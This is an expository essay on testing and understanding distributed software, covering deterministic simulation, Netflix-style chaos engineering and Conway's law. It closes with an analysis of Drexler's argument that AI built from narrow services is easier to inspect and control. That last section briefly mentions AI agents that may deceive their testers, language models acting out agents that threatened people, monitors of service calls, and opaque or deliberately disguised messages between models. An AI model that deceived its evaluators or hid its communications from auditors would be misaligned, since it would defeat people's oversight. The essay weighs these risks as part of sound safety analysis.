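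FoundationDB's developers also estimate that they have run the equivalent of a trillion processor-hours of simulation. Ten thousand processors working for ten years would supply less than a billion. The developers say ten hours of simulated time usually take about one real hour, which would raise that to under nine billion, so most of the trillion probably comes from an allowance they made for how harsh the simulated conditions are. The results they report are easier to interpret. They say Apple's CloudKit service ran the database for more than half a million disk-years (one disk for one year) without corrupting any data, but nobody has compared FoundationDB with a similar database tested in the usual way.

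Others have adopted deterministic simulation testing. According to SE Radio, a member of the original team co-founded Antithesis in 2018 to sell it. The developers of TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, also use it. MacLeod's *Deterministic simulation testing and its use at SurrealDB* (2026) introduces an account from another database maker. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that the method is widely used at AWS. Developers there write tests for particular scenarios, such as a machine failing halfway through a protocol, and can specify orderings of events that have caused bugs before.

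AWS's October 2025 outage began when two copies of an address-updating program acted in an unlucky order, much like the two copies of the payment service. Either nobody had simulated that program or the simulation had missed the ordering. In an episode of Antithesis's BugBash podcast, Brooker discusses how hard it is to apply these techniques to control planes, the software that manages other machines and programs.

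### Where simulation falls short

The first drawback is that developers have to write the system for the simulator. FoundationDB's developers wrote theirs in their own extension of C++ and avoided threads. They mostly did without outside code because it can't run in the simulation. An early version relied on ZooKeeper, a program for coordinating machines, but they replaced it with their own after tests with real faults found two bugs in it. Few companies could rewrite everything they depend on. Others can run their existing software inside a controlled environment, such as the one Antithesis offers, but that environment has to contain all of it.

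Determinism is also easy to lose by accident. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a simple check in which the developers drew one more random number at the end of each simulation and kept it as a fingerprint. If two runs from the same seed end with different fingerprints, the simulation is not deterministic. The developers found a violation of determinism in December 2023. Simulators for software that controls physical machines can also be nondeterministic, and *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes.

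Random seeds explore only the faults that somebody thought to simulate. When Geels and colleagues ran their ring of machines on the internet, their program assumed that any two machines could reach each other, apart from brief interruptions. Some pairs never could, because of how networks choose their routes, and messages went astray. Simulation had missed the problem because the simulator was built on the same assumption. They found it by replaying logs from the real network. *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers run the same code in simulation or on real machines, where faults in the operating system and the deployment scripts can also show up.

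The real bank remains outside the simulation in any case. The shop can simulate a slow or silent bank, but if the real one sometimes approves a charge and later reverses it, and nobody at the shop knows this, no seed will produce that behavior. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same arrangement for AI agents, with scripted replies in place of the model. Simulation can also miss failures caused by overload. FoundationDB's developers say that it can't reliably detect performance problems, and in a simulator where code takes no simulated time to run, a queue may never grow long enough to start a retry storm.

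### Whether this gives back the monolith

Within those limits, simulation restores much of what the shop lost when it split into services. All the parts run in one program again, with one clock and one log, and an engineer can halt everything at a single moment. A simulated run can also be repeated exactly, whereas an ordinary monolith may run differently each time because it reads a real clock and may have several threads. The services can still run separately for customers, so the shop keeps the advantages of splitting them.

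Deterministic simulation works most easily, though, for systems that resemble a monolith in other ways. FoundationDB is one product whose developers share a language and a simulator. Meta has thousands of services in 16 languages, so every team whose service handles a request would have to supply either code that runs under the same controls or a simulated stand-in that behaves like the real service. A stand-in reflects its writer's beliefs about the service, and the failure may come from an error in those beliefs.

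The seed also repeats only simulated runs. Order 1041 went through the real shop without a seed, so the shop needs its traces or the bank's records to establish whether that customer paid twice. When a bug first appears in live use, FoundationDB's developers usually first improve the simulator until it can produce the same failure, then look for the cause. The shop's engineers would have to do the same, but they would first need to learn, probably from the trace, that the bank had taken more than two seconds to answer.

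## Whether deliberate faults show what reading and tracing miss: chaos engineering

A simulated bank behaves only as its programmers expect, so some engineers introduce faults into the real system while customers are using it. The video-streaming company Netflix pioneered this practice, called chaos engineering. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, who worked there, defined it in *Chaos Engineering* (2017) as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in live use.

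Chaos engineering is based on the claim that nobody can learn how a large system responds to faults by studying its parts. Basiri and colleagues argue that specifications of distributed systems are always incomplete, and that combining those of hundreds of services is impractical. They want engineers to treat all the running services as one system and measure what its users get. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, agree with the critics of decomposition that a system built from verified components can still fail.

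In one failure at Netflix, an overloaded server slowed down, and a service that called it kept adding requests to a queue with no size limit until the service ran out of memory. In another, a service returned a temporary error, and the cache in front of it stored the error and returned it to other callers.

Traces of normal operation seldom show the code that handles faults, where many of the worst mistakes are. Yuan and colleagues found that 92% of the catastrophic failures in their sample came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

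### Slowing down the shop's deliveries

Suppose the shop's engineers want to know whether customers can still buy things when the delivery service is slow. The shop takes 1,000 orders a second, spread over 100 copies of the checkout, and booking a van normally takes 90 milliseconds.

1. The engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour that reflects what customers experience. Netflix uses the number of people who start a video each second, and Basiri and colleagues suggest completed purchases per second for a shop.
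2. They predict that slow deliveries won't change this number, because customers will just wait a little longer.
3. They pick 1% of customers at random as an experimental group and another 1% as a control group. Each group gets its own copy of the checkout, which receives 10 orders a second as usual.
4. For the experimental group only, they add 1,500 milliseconds to every call to the delivery service. The checkout waits up to 2,000, so no call times out.
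5. They compare the two groups. Software stops the experiment if the experimental group completes over 20% fewer purchases than the control group in any minute.

Now suppose that each copy of the checkout can make ten delivery calls at once and rejects an order when all ten are in use. Normally, 10 orders a second at 0.09 seconds each keep fewer than one call in use on average. When a call takes 1.59 seconds, the copy can finish only 10 / 1.59, or about 6.3 a second. In the first minute the control group completes about 600 orders and the experimental group about 380, so the software stops the experiment. (A limit of 5% would be only 30 orders, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.)

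The engineers could have calculated this from the code, but only if they had thought to combine the ten-call limit and the two-second timeout with a delay that had never occurred. They can now shorten the timeout and put late bookings in a queue. About 220 customers lost their orders because of the experiment, and the shop has to refund them because it charges the card before it books the van.

### What Netflix ran and what it found

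Netflix began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. According to Basiri and colleagues, Netflix engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a machine. Netflix then added Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise in which engineers simulate the failure of a whole Amazon region and send its customers to other regions. It also added a tool that makes calls between services fail for selected requests.

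*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes ChAP, a platform that runs experiments like the shop's. The paper's main example is the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Viewers should still be able to watch videos without it. The service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers, so ChAP creates two copies of it with two servers each, one for the control group and one for the experimental group. Netflix's entry point tags every request from the chosen users, and the tag travels with the request from service to service, much as a trace identifier does. When a service is about to call bookmarks and finds the tag, it returns an error instead.

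Netflix's usual measurements were about five minutes old, so ChAP used a separate system that counted successful and failed video starts every second. Experiments ran only from 9 to 5 on weekdays, could affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region at once, and stopped automatically if customers were suffering.

Few teams used ChAP when they had to design their own experiments. The platform's engineers then wrote software to generate and rank experiments. It gave priority to calls that many requests used, that had many retries configured, or that had a fallback (a substitute response for when a call fails). It excluded any experiment it classified as unsafe, such as failing a service that had no fallback.

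The experiments revealed several wrong timeouts and some services that were more important to customers than their owners had intended. In one case, Basiri and colleagues added about 900 milliseconds to a call. All the threads reserved for that call were soon waiting, and the calling service began using its fallback for every request. The solution was to shorten the timeout, which was far longer than the call normally needed.

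Engineers could find some problems without injecting a fault. To generate experiments, the software had to collect each service's timeouts and retry limits in one place, which made some inconsistent settings easy to spot, such as code that stopped waiting after one second for a call that was allowed four.

A member of the platform team had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious. Faults that affected only a small group of users were also hard to detect. If videos stopped working on one uncommon brand of television, the total number of video starts would hardly change. Error counts are more sensitive, but one faulty device that keeps retrying can distort them.

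### Too many combinations

Testing one fault at a time isn't enough, because a fallback can fail as well. But the number of combinations grows quickly. For 100 services, if each experiment takes ten minutes and they run one after another:

| Services failing together | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 17 hours |
| 2 | 4,950 | 34 days |
| 3 | 161,700 | 3.1 years |

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations in all, or about 10³⁰. The table also includes only one kind of failure per service. If each service can return an error or respond slowly, each triple has eight versions, and testing them all takes about 1.3 million experiments. Engineers can't ignore triples, because Yuan and colleagues needed up to three events to reproduce 90% of the failures they studied.

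*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes the two usual ways to choose which faults to inject: at random or by expert judgment. Random choice is simple, but it wastes time on faults that can't affect users and rarely finds failures that require a combination of faults. Experts choose better, but every service needs one, and Alvaro and Tymon object that the expert's model of the system stays "hidden away in a person's brain".

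### Working back from success

Lineage-driven fault injection uses records of successful requests to choose which faults to try. It rests on the idea that a system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to get the right result. Only faults that block every known way are worth testing. In the shop, it would work like this:

1. The trace of a successful order lists the checkout, payment, stock and delivery services. As far as anyone can tell from this trace, losing any of them would stop the order.
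2. The software makes the delivery service fail for a similar order. The order still succeeds, and its trace shows the booking going into the new queue.
3. The software combines the two traces into a formula:

```
order succeeds = checkout AND payment AND stock AND (delivery OR queue)
```

4. It looks for the smallest sets of faults that make the formula false. These are the checkout alone, payment alone, stock alone, and delivery together with the queue.
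5. It tries each of them. If an order still succeeds, the new trace reveals another fallback, and the software adds it to the formula and solves it again.

Five components can fail in 31 combinations, but here five experiments cover them all, counting the one in step 2. For example, making the queue fail on its own is pointless while deliveries work. The method also reveals the queue, which appears in no ordinary trace until a delivery booking fails.

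The original version ran programs in simulation and could repeat a request exactly. Netflix had no full-scale test environment, and its services changed constantly, so Alvaro and colleagues grouped requests that used the same set of services and treated them as repeats of one request. Software learned to predict a new request's group from details such as the type of device. An experiment counted as finding a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed, which reduced false alarms but would miss a fault that harmed one request in three. Some injected faults also broke error reporting, so the researchers counted missing reports as failures.

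They tested the method on the request that starts the Netflix application and loads the first list of videos, which involves about 100 services according to Alvaro and Andrus's slides. After just under 200 experiments, the software had no combinations left to test and had found 11 new critical failures that could prevent people from watching. Several of these failures occurred only with more than one fault. In one experiment that caused no failure, the software disabled the cache that held the list of videos, and a set of other services rebuilt the list.

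This is strong evidence that records can guide experiments well, though the researchers called the results preliminary and tested only one type of request in detail. The search covers only the possibilities in the software's model, which assumes that a request that once succeeded despite certain faults always will. Alvaro and Tymon regard this as a shortcoming because it ignores timing. Testers using their method could conclude that a retry protects the shop against a slow bank and never discover that the retry sometimes charges the customer twice. The method also depends on good traces, and those from Alibaba and Uber had many gaps.

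### Faults before release

Engineers can also look for such mistakes before customers use the code. *Researching Microservice Resilience* (Meiklejohn, 2021) introduced Filibuster, a tool that Meiklejohn and others at Carnegie Mellon University built for use during development. It uses tests that developers have already written. If the shop has a test that places an order and checks that it succeeds, Filibuster runs the test, records each call between services, and reruns the test with those calls failing in different ways. The developer must then decide what the right outcome is, for example whether an order should succeed without a van.

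The number of combinations Filibuster must test grows in the same way. Meiklejohn (2021) proposes in *Dynamic Reduction* to test fewer of them, because callers see only a service's responses, not what happens inside it. If the payment service gives the checkout the same error whether the bank is down or slow, the checkout's reaction needs testing only once. This applies Parnas's argument for hiding details to testing. The reduction is valid only if the two cases look the same to the checkout, including how long the response takes.

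Meiklejohn also explored the method at the delivery company DoorDash. Assad, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2024) extended it to database failures, which Filibuster had not covered. *Automated Network-Level Fault Injection Testing of Microservice Architectures* moves the faults into the network, so that a tool can be used more widely. Testing before release protects customers, but a developer's test environment may not have the settings, load or data that cause problems in live use.

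### Whether it prevents outages

Engineers have shown that these methods find weaknesses, but there is much less evidence that companies using them have fewer or shorter outages. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 sources on chaos engineering published from 2016 to April 2024. The academic sources most often proposed a new technique or tool, typically without fully testing its value. The reviewers called for studies of how teams adopt the method, acquire the skills and manage the costs.

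They also listed eight kinds of measurement for evaluating experiments. Most describe what happens during the experiment, such as response times rising from 18 to 27 milliseconds when part of a system shuts down, and don't show whether outages become rarer. Two, the average time between failures and the average time to recover, could show this if researchers compared companies that adopted chaos engineering with similar ones that didn't. Even then, companies that adopt it may also be improving their reliability in other ways.

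In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 texts by practitioners, but 32 of these came from the websites of vendors, who have a reason to emphasise benefits. The paper also mentions a study by Tucker and others, who used historical data to identify cases where chaos engineering could have benefited a business. That study only estimates what chaos engineering might have prevented, and Netflix's own account lists the weaknesses found but not any outages avoided.

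### Objections and replies

Critics can object that engineers test only the faults they imagine. Alvaro and Tymon reply that engineers don't have to imagine every cause, because a caller experiences any fault as an error, a corrupted response or a delay. They conjecture that adding delays where services meet would expose most bugs in fault handling, since ordinary tests can cover errors and corrupted responses. But Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Netflix coped well when a service returned errors. In a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that callers use to find them, a kind of failure the experimenters' tool couldn't imitate. Engineers also choose what to measure, so they can miss problems their measurements don't capture. For example, the shop's count of completed purchases would not reveal double charges.

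Results also go out of date. Netflix's engineers changed code or settings hundreds of times a day, and the set of services at Meta changed daily. Basiri and colleagues accept that confidence in a result declines over time, and they respond by repeating experiments automatically. This works as long as somebody has time to examine the failures.

Experimenting on live customers can harm them, and stopping early limits the harm but does not undo it. Fossati and colleagues found that many practitioners now emphasise containing the impact. Alvaro and colleagues think live experiments may be worthwhile even for a company with a good test environment, because only real users' devices show whether the system worked for them.

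Keeping an experiment small also limits what engineers can learn from it. If the shop makes the bank appear to fail for 1% of orders, and each of those orders triggers nine attempts instead of one, the bank would get at most 8% more calls. If the bank really fails for everyone, it gets nine times as many calls as usual. A shop could therefore pass an experiment on 1% of customers and still suffer a retry storm on the day of the sale. Larger exercises such as Chaos Kong come closer to testing this, but at greater risk.

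The last objection is that a passed experiment doesn't show why the system coped. If orders continue while the delivery service is down, a well-designed queue may be holding them, or the checkout may be ignoring the error and selling goods that nobody will deliver. Traces can show which is happening. In *Co-evolving Tracing and Fault Injection*, Bittman, Miller and Alvaro (2019) built a tool that combines introducing faults, which tests whether a system copes, with tracing, which helps people understand how the effects spread. Alvaro and Tymon admit that finding a bug is only the first step in debugging it, and they suggest following a failed experiment by comparing records of the successful and failed runs, as the tool that helped Zhou's students did.

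## Whether anyone understands the whole: Conway's law and divided teams

A tool that compares a failed run with a successful one can show where they differ, but a person still has to work out why the difference matters. If a separate team owns each of the shop's four services, that person may know only one of them. How well anyone understands a divided system therefore depends on how the company assigns people to services, as well as on how it splits the code.

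### Conway's argument

In *How do committees invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations tend to produce designs that copy their own communication structures. According to his account on dotat.at, the Harvard Business Review rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis, and the magazine Datamation published it instead. Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

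Conway's reasoning, in the full text that Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints, starts with two drawings. One shows the system, with a point for each part and a line between any two parts that communicate. The other shows the organisation in the same way, with a point for each group of designers. He then argued as follows:

1. For every part of the system, some group designed it.
2. If two parts communicate, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so a line joins the two groups as well.
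3. If two parts don't communicate, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins the groups.
4. If every part has its own group, the two drawings are therefore identical. If one group designed several parts, the drawing of the organisation is the drawing of the system with those parts merged into one point.

Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks and conceded in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. The third step is doubtful because groups can talk every day about parts that never call each other. The second step holds only if designers negotiate, but they may simply read a published interface and start using it. Even if they negotiate, they may leave something out. For example, the checkout and payment teams could agree on the amount, the currency and the card details without discussing how long a charge takes.

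Conway's argument about what a group can't design is more persuasive. A company has to form its teams before it knows much about the system, and teams with no way to communicate can't pursue a design that requires them to. Conway concluded that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". In one of his examples, a research organisation assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler ran in three.

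Conway also explained how a large system outgrows everyone's understanding. Designers delegate when the system approaches the limits of what they can comprehend. They can either simplify it until they understand it or lose control of it. Managers push them to delegate because missing a deadline with staff to spare looks like mismanagement. As the staff grows, communication breaks up. Ten people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225, so companies have to restrict who talks to whom. If 50 people communicate only with their managers and subordinates, they use just 49 of those links.

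### Comparing firms with open projects

In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested whether different kinds of organisation write differently structured programs for the same job. They compared open-source projects, whose contributors are often volunteers in many countries, with small teams working in one place, usually inside a firm. GnuCash, an open-source program for managing money, had 138 contributors in 27 countries, while a "handful" of programmers at a single site wrote its commercial counterpart, MyBooks.

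They measured each program's propagation cost, the average share of its source files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of calls. Suppose the shop's monolith has four files, and checkout calls the other three. Counting each file as depending on itself, checkout depends on four files and the others on one each, so the propagation cost is 7 out of a possible 16, or 44%. If somebody adds a call from delivery to checkout, delivery also depends on all four files, and the propagation cost rises to 10 out of 16, or 63%.

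| Type of program | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Small, close team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
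| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source program had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of 2.3 to 6.1. (The paper's summary gives a factor of up to eight, which doesn't match these figures.) The number of direct calls explains only part of the gap. StarCalc had a lower density of direct calls than Gnumeric, but its calls formed longer chains.

Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes to it and four people about 70%, so in practice a small team had written it. This fits Conway's law well. But StarCalc also had the highest propagation cost among the closed-source programs, so spreadsheets may simply be hard to divide. Gnumeric's tangled code may also have driven contributors away, in which case the design shaped the organisation.

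MacCormack and colleagues offered two explanations for the overall pattern. People who share an office can easily use one another's code, so connections build up without anyone planning them. Alternatively, founders of open projects may choose a modular design because volunteers can't contribute to a program they would have to understand completely. Volunteers may also join only projects that are already modular. The sample can't separate these explanations because it has only five types of program, the open-source versions often came later and could benefit from earlier experience, and the two kinds of organisation differ in location, goals, authority and pay all at once.

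The researchers also noticed that the commercial managers they worked with almost always believed their designs were highly modular, but the boxes these managers drew on whiteboards rarely matched the calls in the code. People can therefore share a simple but wrong picture of the whole system.

### Organisation and faults in Windows Vista

If poor communication between people causes faults, knowing who wrote a component should help predict whether it will fail. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested this in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, using Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries (compiled files).

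For each binary they calculated eight measures, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of those had left the company, and how many organisations within Microsoft had each made over 10% of the changes. Another measure was the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made at least 75% of the changes. If that level is near the bottom, a small group clearly owns the binary.

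They fitted a statistical model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits and compared the model with others based on more traditional measures.

| What the model used | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that it flagged |
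|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies on other binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both counts, and it was tested on a large commercial product instead of student programs. But this isn't a clean test of Conway's law, because two of the model's eight measures are the number of engineers and the number of changes. Large or difficult binaries probably attract more of both, and would fail more often however the staff were organised. The model based on code changes also counted how often people edited each binary, so the two models overlap. The comparison supports looking at who wrote a component when deciding what to test, but it doesn't show that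 reorganising the staff would have prevented failures.

### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies from software, cars, aircraft and other industries. "Mirroring" is their term for the match between technical dependencies and links between people, such as regular communication, a shared site or a common employer. Sixty-eight of the studies asked whether the match exists:

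| | Studies | Clear match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries | 50 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 28% | 17% | 56% |

The review's findings on open projects seem to contradict MacCormack's because the two studies measured different things. MacCormack and colleagues found that scattered contributors write more modular programs. Most of the studies of open projects in the review examined whether people working on connected parts talk to each other, and often they didn't. In FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, developers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day. Colfer and Baldwin explain that such contributors can coordinate through the code itself, because anyone can read the current version, change it, test it and go back to the old version if the change does damage. Conway assumed that designers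 have to negotiate, but shared code replaces some of that negotiation.

The other 74 studies asked whether a match helps. Matching firms often did well, but in five cases they missed innovations that cut across their internal boundaries. In ten cases, firms divided their work into modules before they understood how the parts depended on each other, and did badly. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier written specifications for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of them and the design failed. The second attempt succeeded after engineers from both companies began meeting in person and phoning each other daily.

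Firms did well in all 20 studies where their organization only partly matched their product's structure, usually because they deliberately learned about technology outside their own tasks. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers tend to study successful firms, so we can't tell from these 20 how often the approach fails. The shop could try it with little effort by having the payment team learn how the checkout's timeouts work without taking over the checkout's code.

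### What each team knows

*Architectures, Coordination, and Distance* (1999) cites Parnas's description of a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Organizations that give each service its own team apply this literally. Each team can get to know its service very well, partly because nobody expects it to know the other services.

Before order 1041, the shop's checkout team knew about the retry but assumed that an unanswered charge hadn't happened. The payment team knew that the bank could be slow but assumed that each request was a separate purchase. Both teams described their own services correctly. Someone who knew about both the retry and the slow bank could have predicted the double charge, but nobody at the shop knew both. Google built Dapper partly because none of its engineers knew every service well. At Meta, teams added and removed services daily, so even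 a complete picture would soon have been out of date.

The SNAFUcatchers, a group of software companies and researchers at Ohio State University, examined how engineers cope with surprises like this. Their 2017 report, STELLA, drew on engineers' reviews of real incidents that arose from unanticipated interactions between components. The SNAFUcatchers pointed out that engineers never see a running system directly. They see screens, logs and alerts, and from these each builds a mental model of how the system works. These models are incomplete, differ from person to person, and go out of date without their owners noticing. David Woods, one of the researchers, had earlier proposed that the accuracy of any one person's model falls rapidly as a system becomes more complex.

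An incident exposes the errors in these models. At the shop, the checkout engineer might say the charge failed while the payment engineer says it went through. They then have to find out which assumption was wrong, and a written review afterwards lets colleagues correct their own models. STELLA supports this with detailed accounts of a few incidents, so it shows how engineers repair their understanding but not how often divided teams cause or prolong an outage.

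Engineers have to find each other before they can compare models. Nagappan and colleagues summarise research by Herbsleb and Grinter on software teams in Germany and the UK. Few of the engineers met by chance. They often didn't know whom to ask, found it hard to start a conversation or to communicate once they had, and didn't fully trust one another. These barriers may partly explain why the companies that Zhou and colleagues interviewed took longer to deal with faults that spanned several services, but that study didn't separate the effect of the number of services from the effect of the number of teams.

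### A monolith's staff don't know the whole either

Defenders of services can reply that people lose sight of the whole in any large system, and Vista is good evidence for this. Thousands of engineers worked on it, and only a third had contributed code to either of the two previous versions of Windows, XP and Server 2003. A binary carried over from an earlier version had 31 engineers on average, of whom two had worked on the same binary for Server 2003 and 14 had no released code in any earlier Windows. Managers had some of the missing experience, since 61% of the engineers had a manager who had contributed to XP or Server 2003. A small team that keeps one service for years might well know it better than those 31 engineers knew their binary.

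Companies can also use Conway's law deliberately, by choosing the design they want and forming teams to match. Conway recommended organising designers according to their need to communicate, but he warned that the first design is almost never the best, so the organisation has to be able to change. His word "constrained" is too strong, because close teams can sometimes produce a modular design. Colfer and Baldwin describe how outside developers rejected the code of Netscape's Mozilla browser as too complex, and how a team inside the company then made it more modular without changing what it did.

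Forming teams around services works only if the boundaries are right. If the checkout and payment teams have to discuss timeouts, retries and order numbers every week, the shop might do better with one team, even if it keeps two services.

That possibility makes it hard to say how much of the problem comes from services. A system's size, the division of its code and the division of its staff can vary separately. One team could run all four of the shop's services and still have to deal with lost replies and four logs, but the same people would know about both the retry and the slow bank. Forty teams could write one monolith, and none of them might know how the whole program works, even though calls between its modules never time out. The studies of Vista and of open-source programs compared components or organisations, not services with a monolith, so they can't show how the network itself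 affects people's understanding.

In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared the failures of Vista components written by teams in one place with those of components written by teams spread over several. The difference was negligible, and it shrank further when they accounted for the number of developers who had worked on each component. In Vista, distance between engineers seems to have mattered much less than their number. But these engineers all worked for one company on one product, so the result may not apply to a shop that depends on a bank whose engineers it can't contact.

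## The claim that AI built from services would be easier to inspect

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to choose between one large system and many smaller ones. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that many smaller systems could together do everything a single powerful one could, and that people would find them easier to understand and control. He based this partly on software engineering, so evidence from large software systems bears directly on his claim. He wrote that breaking large functions into smaller ones had been "essential to making systems comprehensible".

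### What Drexler claimed

Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a common picture of advanced AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent can do any intellectual task, pursues open-ended goals and improves itself. An AI service performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or proving a theorem. Broad services call narrower ones, and some services develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI.

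Drexler's main reason was the division of labour. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers. Each group can learn its field without knowing much about the others, and whoever coordinates them needs only a little of what each one knows. An AI system that did the whole job would have to cover the same fields. He concluded that packing them into one black-box system would "reproduce the task structure inside the box while making its organization opaque".

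He cited a translation system in which one component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. The small networks developed specialities during training without anyone assigning them. This shows that specialisation tends to arise on its own, but not that people can inspect it, because it arose inside one trained system whose interfaces nobody had designed for people to read.

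Drexler accepted that people usually can't read the inner workings of a neural network, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. He thought they could instead control the boundaries between components. A component can't pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. Monitors can also watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a call to one for making neurotoxins could set off an alarm.

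Say the shop wants AI to handle complaints like the one about order 1041. It could give one large model access to its records and refund system and tell it to deal with each complaint. Or it could use four services:

- a reader, which turns the customer's message into a claim, such as "charged twice for order 1041";
- an investigator, which looks up the charges and lists what it found;
- a judge, which decides from the claim and the findings whether to give a refund;
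- a critic, which looks for mistakes in the decision before an ordinary program pays the money.

An auditor can then read the claim, the findings, the decision and the criticism. This makes the four services easier to inspect than the single model if four premises hold, though Drexler doesn't set them out in this form:

1. Each service does a task bounded enough to test.
2. People can read what passes between the services.
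3. What they read there is enough to judge the whole system.
4. Developers will keep this structure.

### Testing one service at a time

In 2019 Drexler expected efficiency to keep AI services narrow. Developers pay for computing power, so they would leave out whatever a task doesn't need, and a translation system would never plan a route for a car. A tester would then have only a few kinds of behaviour to check.

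Later events have weakened this part of the argument most. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, objected that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had left the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler acknowledged the same year that he had expected specialised systems, but that one general technology now translated, summarised, answered medical questions and wrote code. He argued that general ability makes specialising easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a task with extra training or just instructions.

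In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler wrote that division of labour "does not imply division of competence", and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The shop's four services may therefore be the same model with four sets of instructions. The reader service could then do anything the single agent could, if it had the same data and permissions.

Limits on data and permissions are still very useful. If the reader has no access to the refund system, nobody has to test whether it ever pays a refund. This is close to what the frame rule guarantees for memory. An instruction to "only summarise the complaint" gives no such guarantee, and a service can still behave badly within its permissions in ways that tests miss. If the judge makes a harmful mistake in 1 case in 10,000, a team that runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. If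 the shop receives 5,000 complaints a day, the judge will make one such mistake about every two days.

Testing components separately has one advantage for AI that doesn't matter for ordinary software. Drexler pointed out that an agent with its own goals may have a reason to deceive its testers, so good test results are ambiguous, whereas a component that only predicts what people would approve of has no such reason. This argument is strongest for components that can do little else. In his essay on open agencies, he noted that language models can act out agents with goals, and that some had threatened people they treated as enemies.

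Even perfect tests of the four services would establish only claims about the individual services. The shop's double charge and many of the cloud failures that Tang and colleagues studied happened while every part met its own specification.

### Reading the messages

The claim is strongest when services write to one another in ordinary language. In Drexler's open agency, several models propose plans, other models criticise them, people choose one with the models' help, and further systems carry out the steps within fixed budgets and deadlines. The plan must make sense to the systems that carry it out, so it exists outside the model that produced it. Drexler adds, "with caveats", that people may be able to read it too. He also suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

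A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* replied that developers would probably make a single general system write out its plans too, so written plans would not distinguish the two designs. The commenter also thought written plans were not enough without methods for examining the model's internal workings. If the shop's single agent has to write down its findings before it pays a refund, an auditor can read written findings in either design. The services still have one advantage, because the judge sees only what the investigator sent, while the single agent does not have to rely on its notes.

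Drexler himself predicts in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) that models will stop exchanging text and start exchanging vectors, the lists of numbers in which they represent meaning internally. The investigator might then send the judge several thousand numbers instead of "two approved charges, two seconds apart". The same essay describes such systems as having explicit interfaces and as easier to read than a single large model. But an interface can be explicit, in that everyone knows where it is and what crosses it, and still be much harder to inspect because no one can read the contents.

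His 2019 report suggests a partial remedy, in which developers train another network to extract a particular kind of information from an opaque message. If the network can recover the customer's address from the investigator's numbers, the numbers contain the address. Failure is weaker evidence that the address is missing, because a better network might have found it. Drexler excluded deliberately disguised messages from this proposal. The auditor also has to decide in advance what information to look for, just as the student in Zhou's experiment had to guess which part of a service's state to record.

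His stronger remedy doesn't require anyone to read anything. If the shop never gives the investigator card numbers, the investigator can't leak them in any encoding. But this depends on knowing every route by which information can reach the investigator. In ordinary software, these routes include shared libraries, databases and, in one case, the temperature of a machine.

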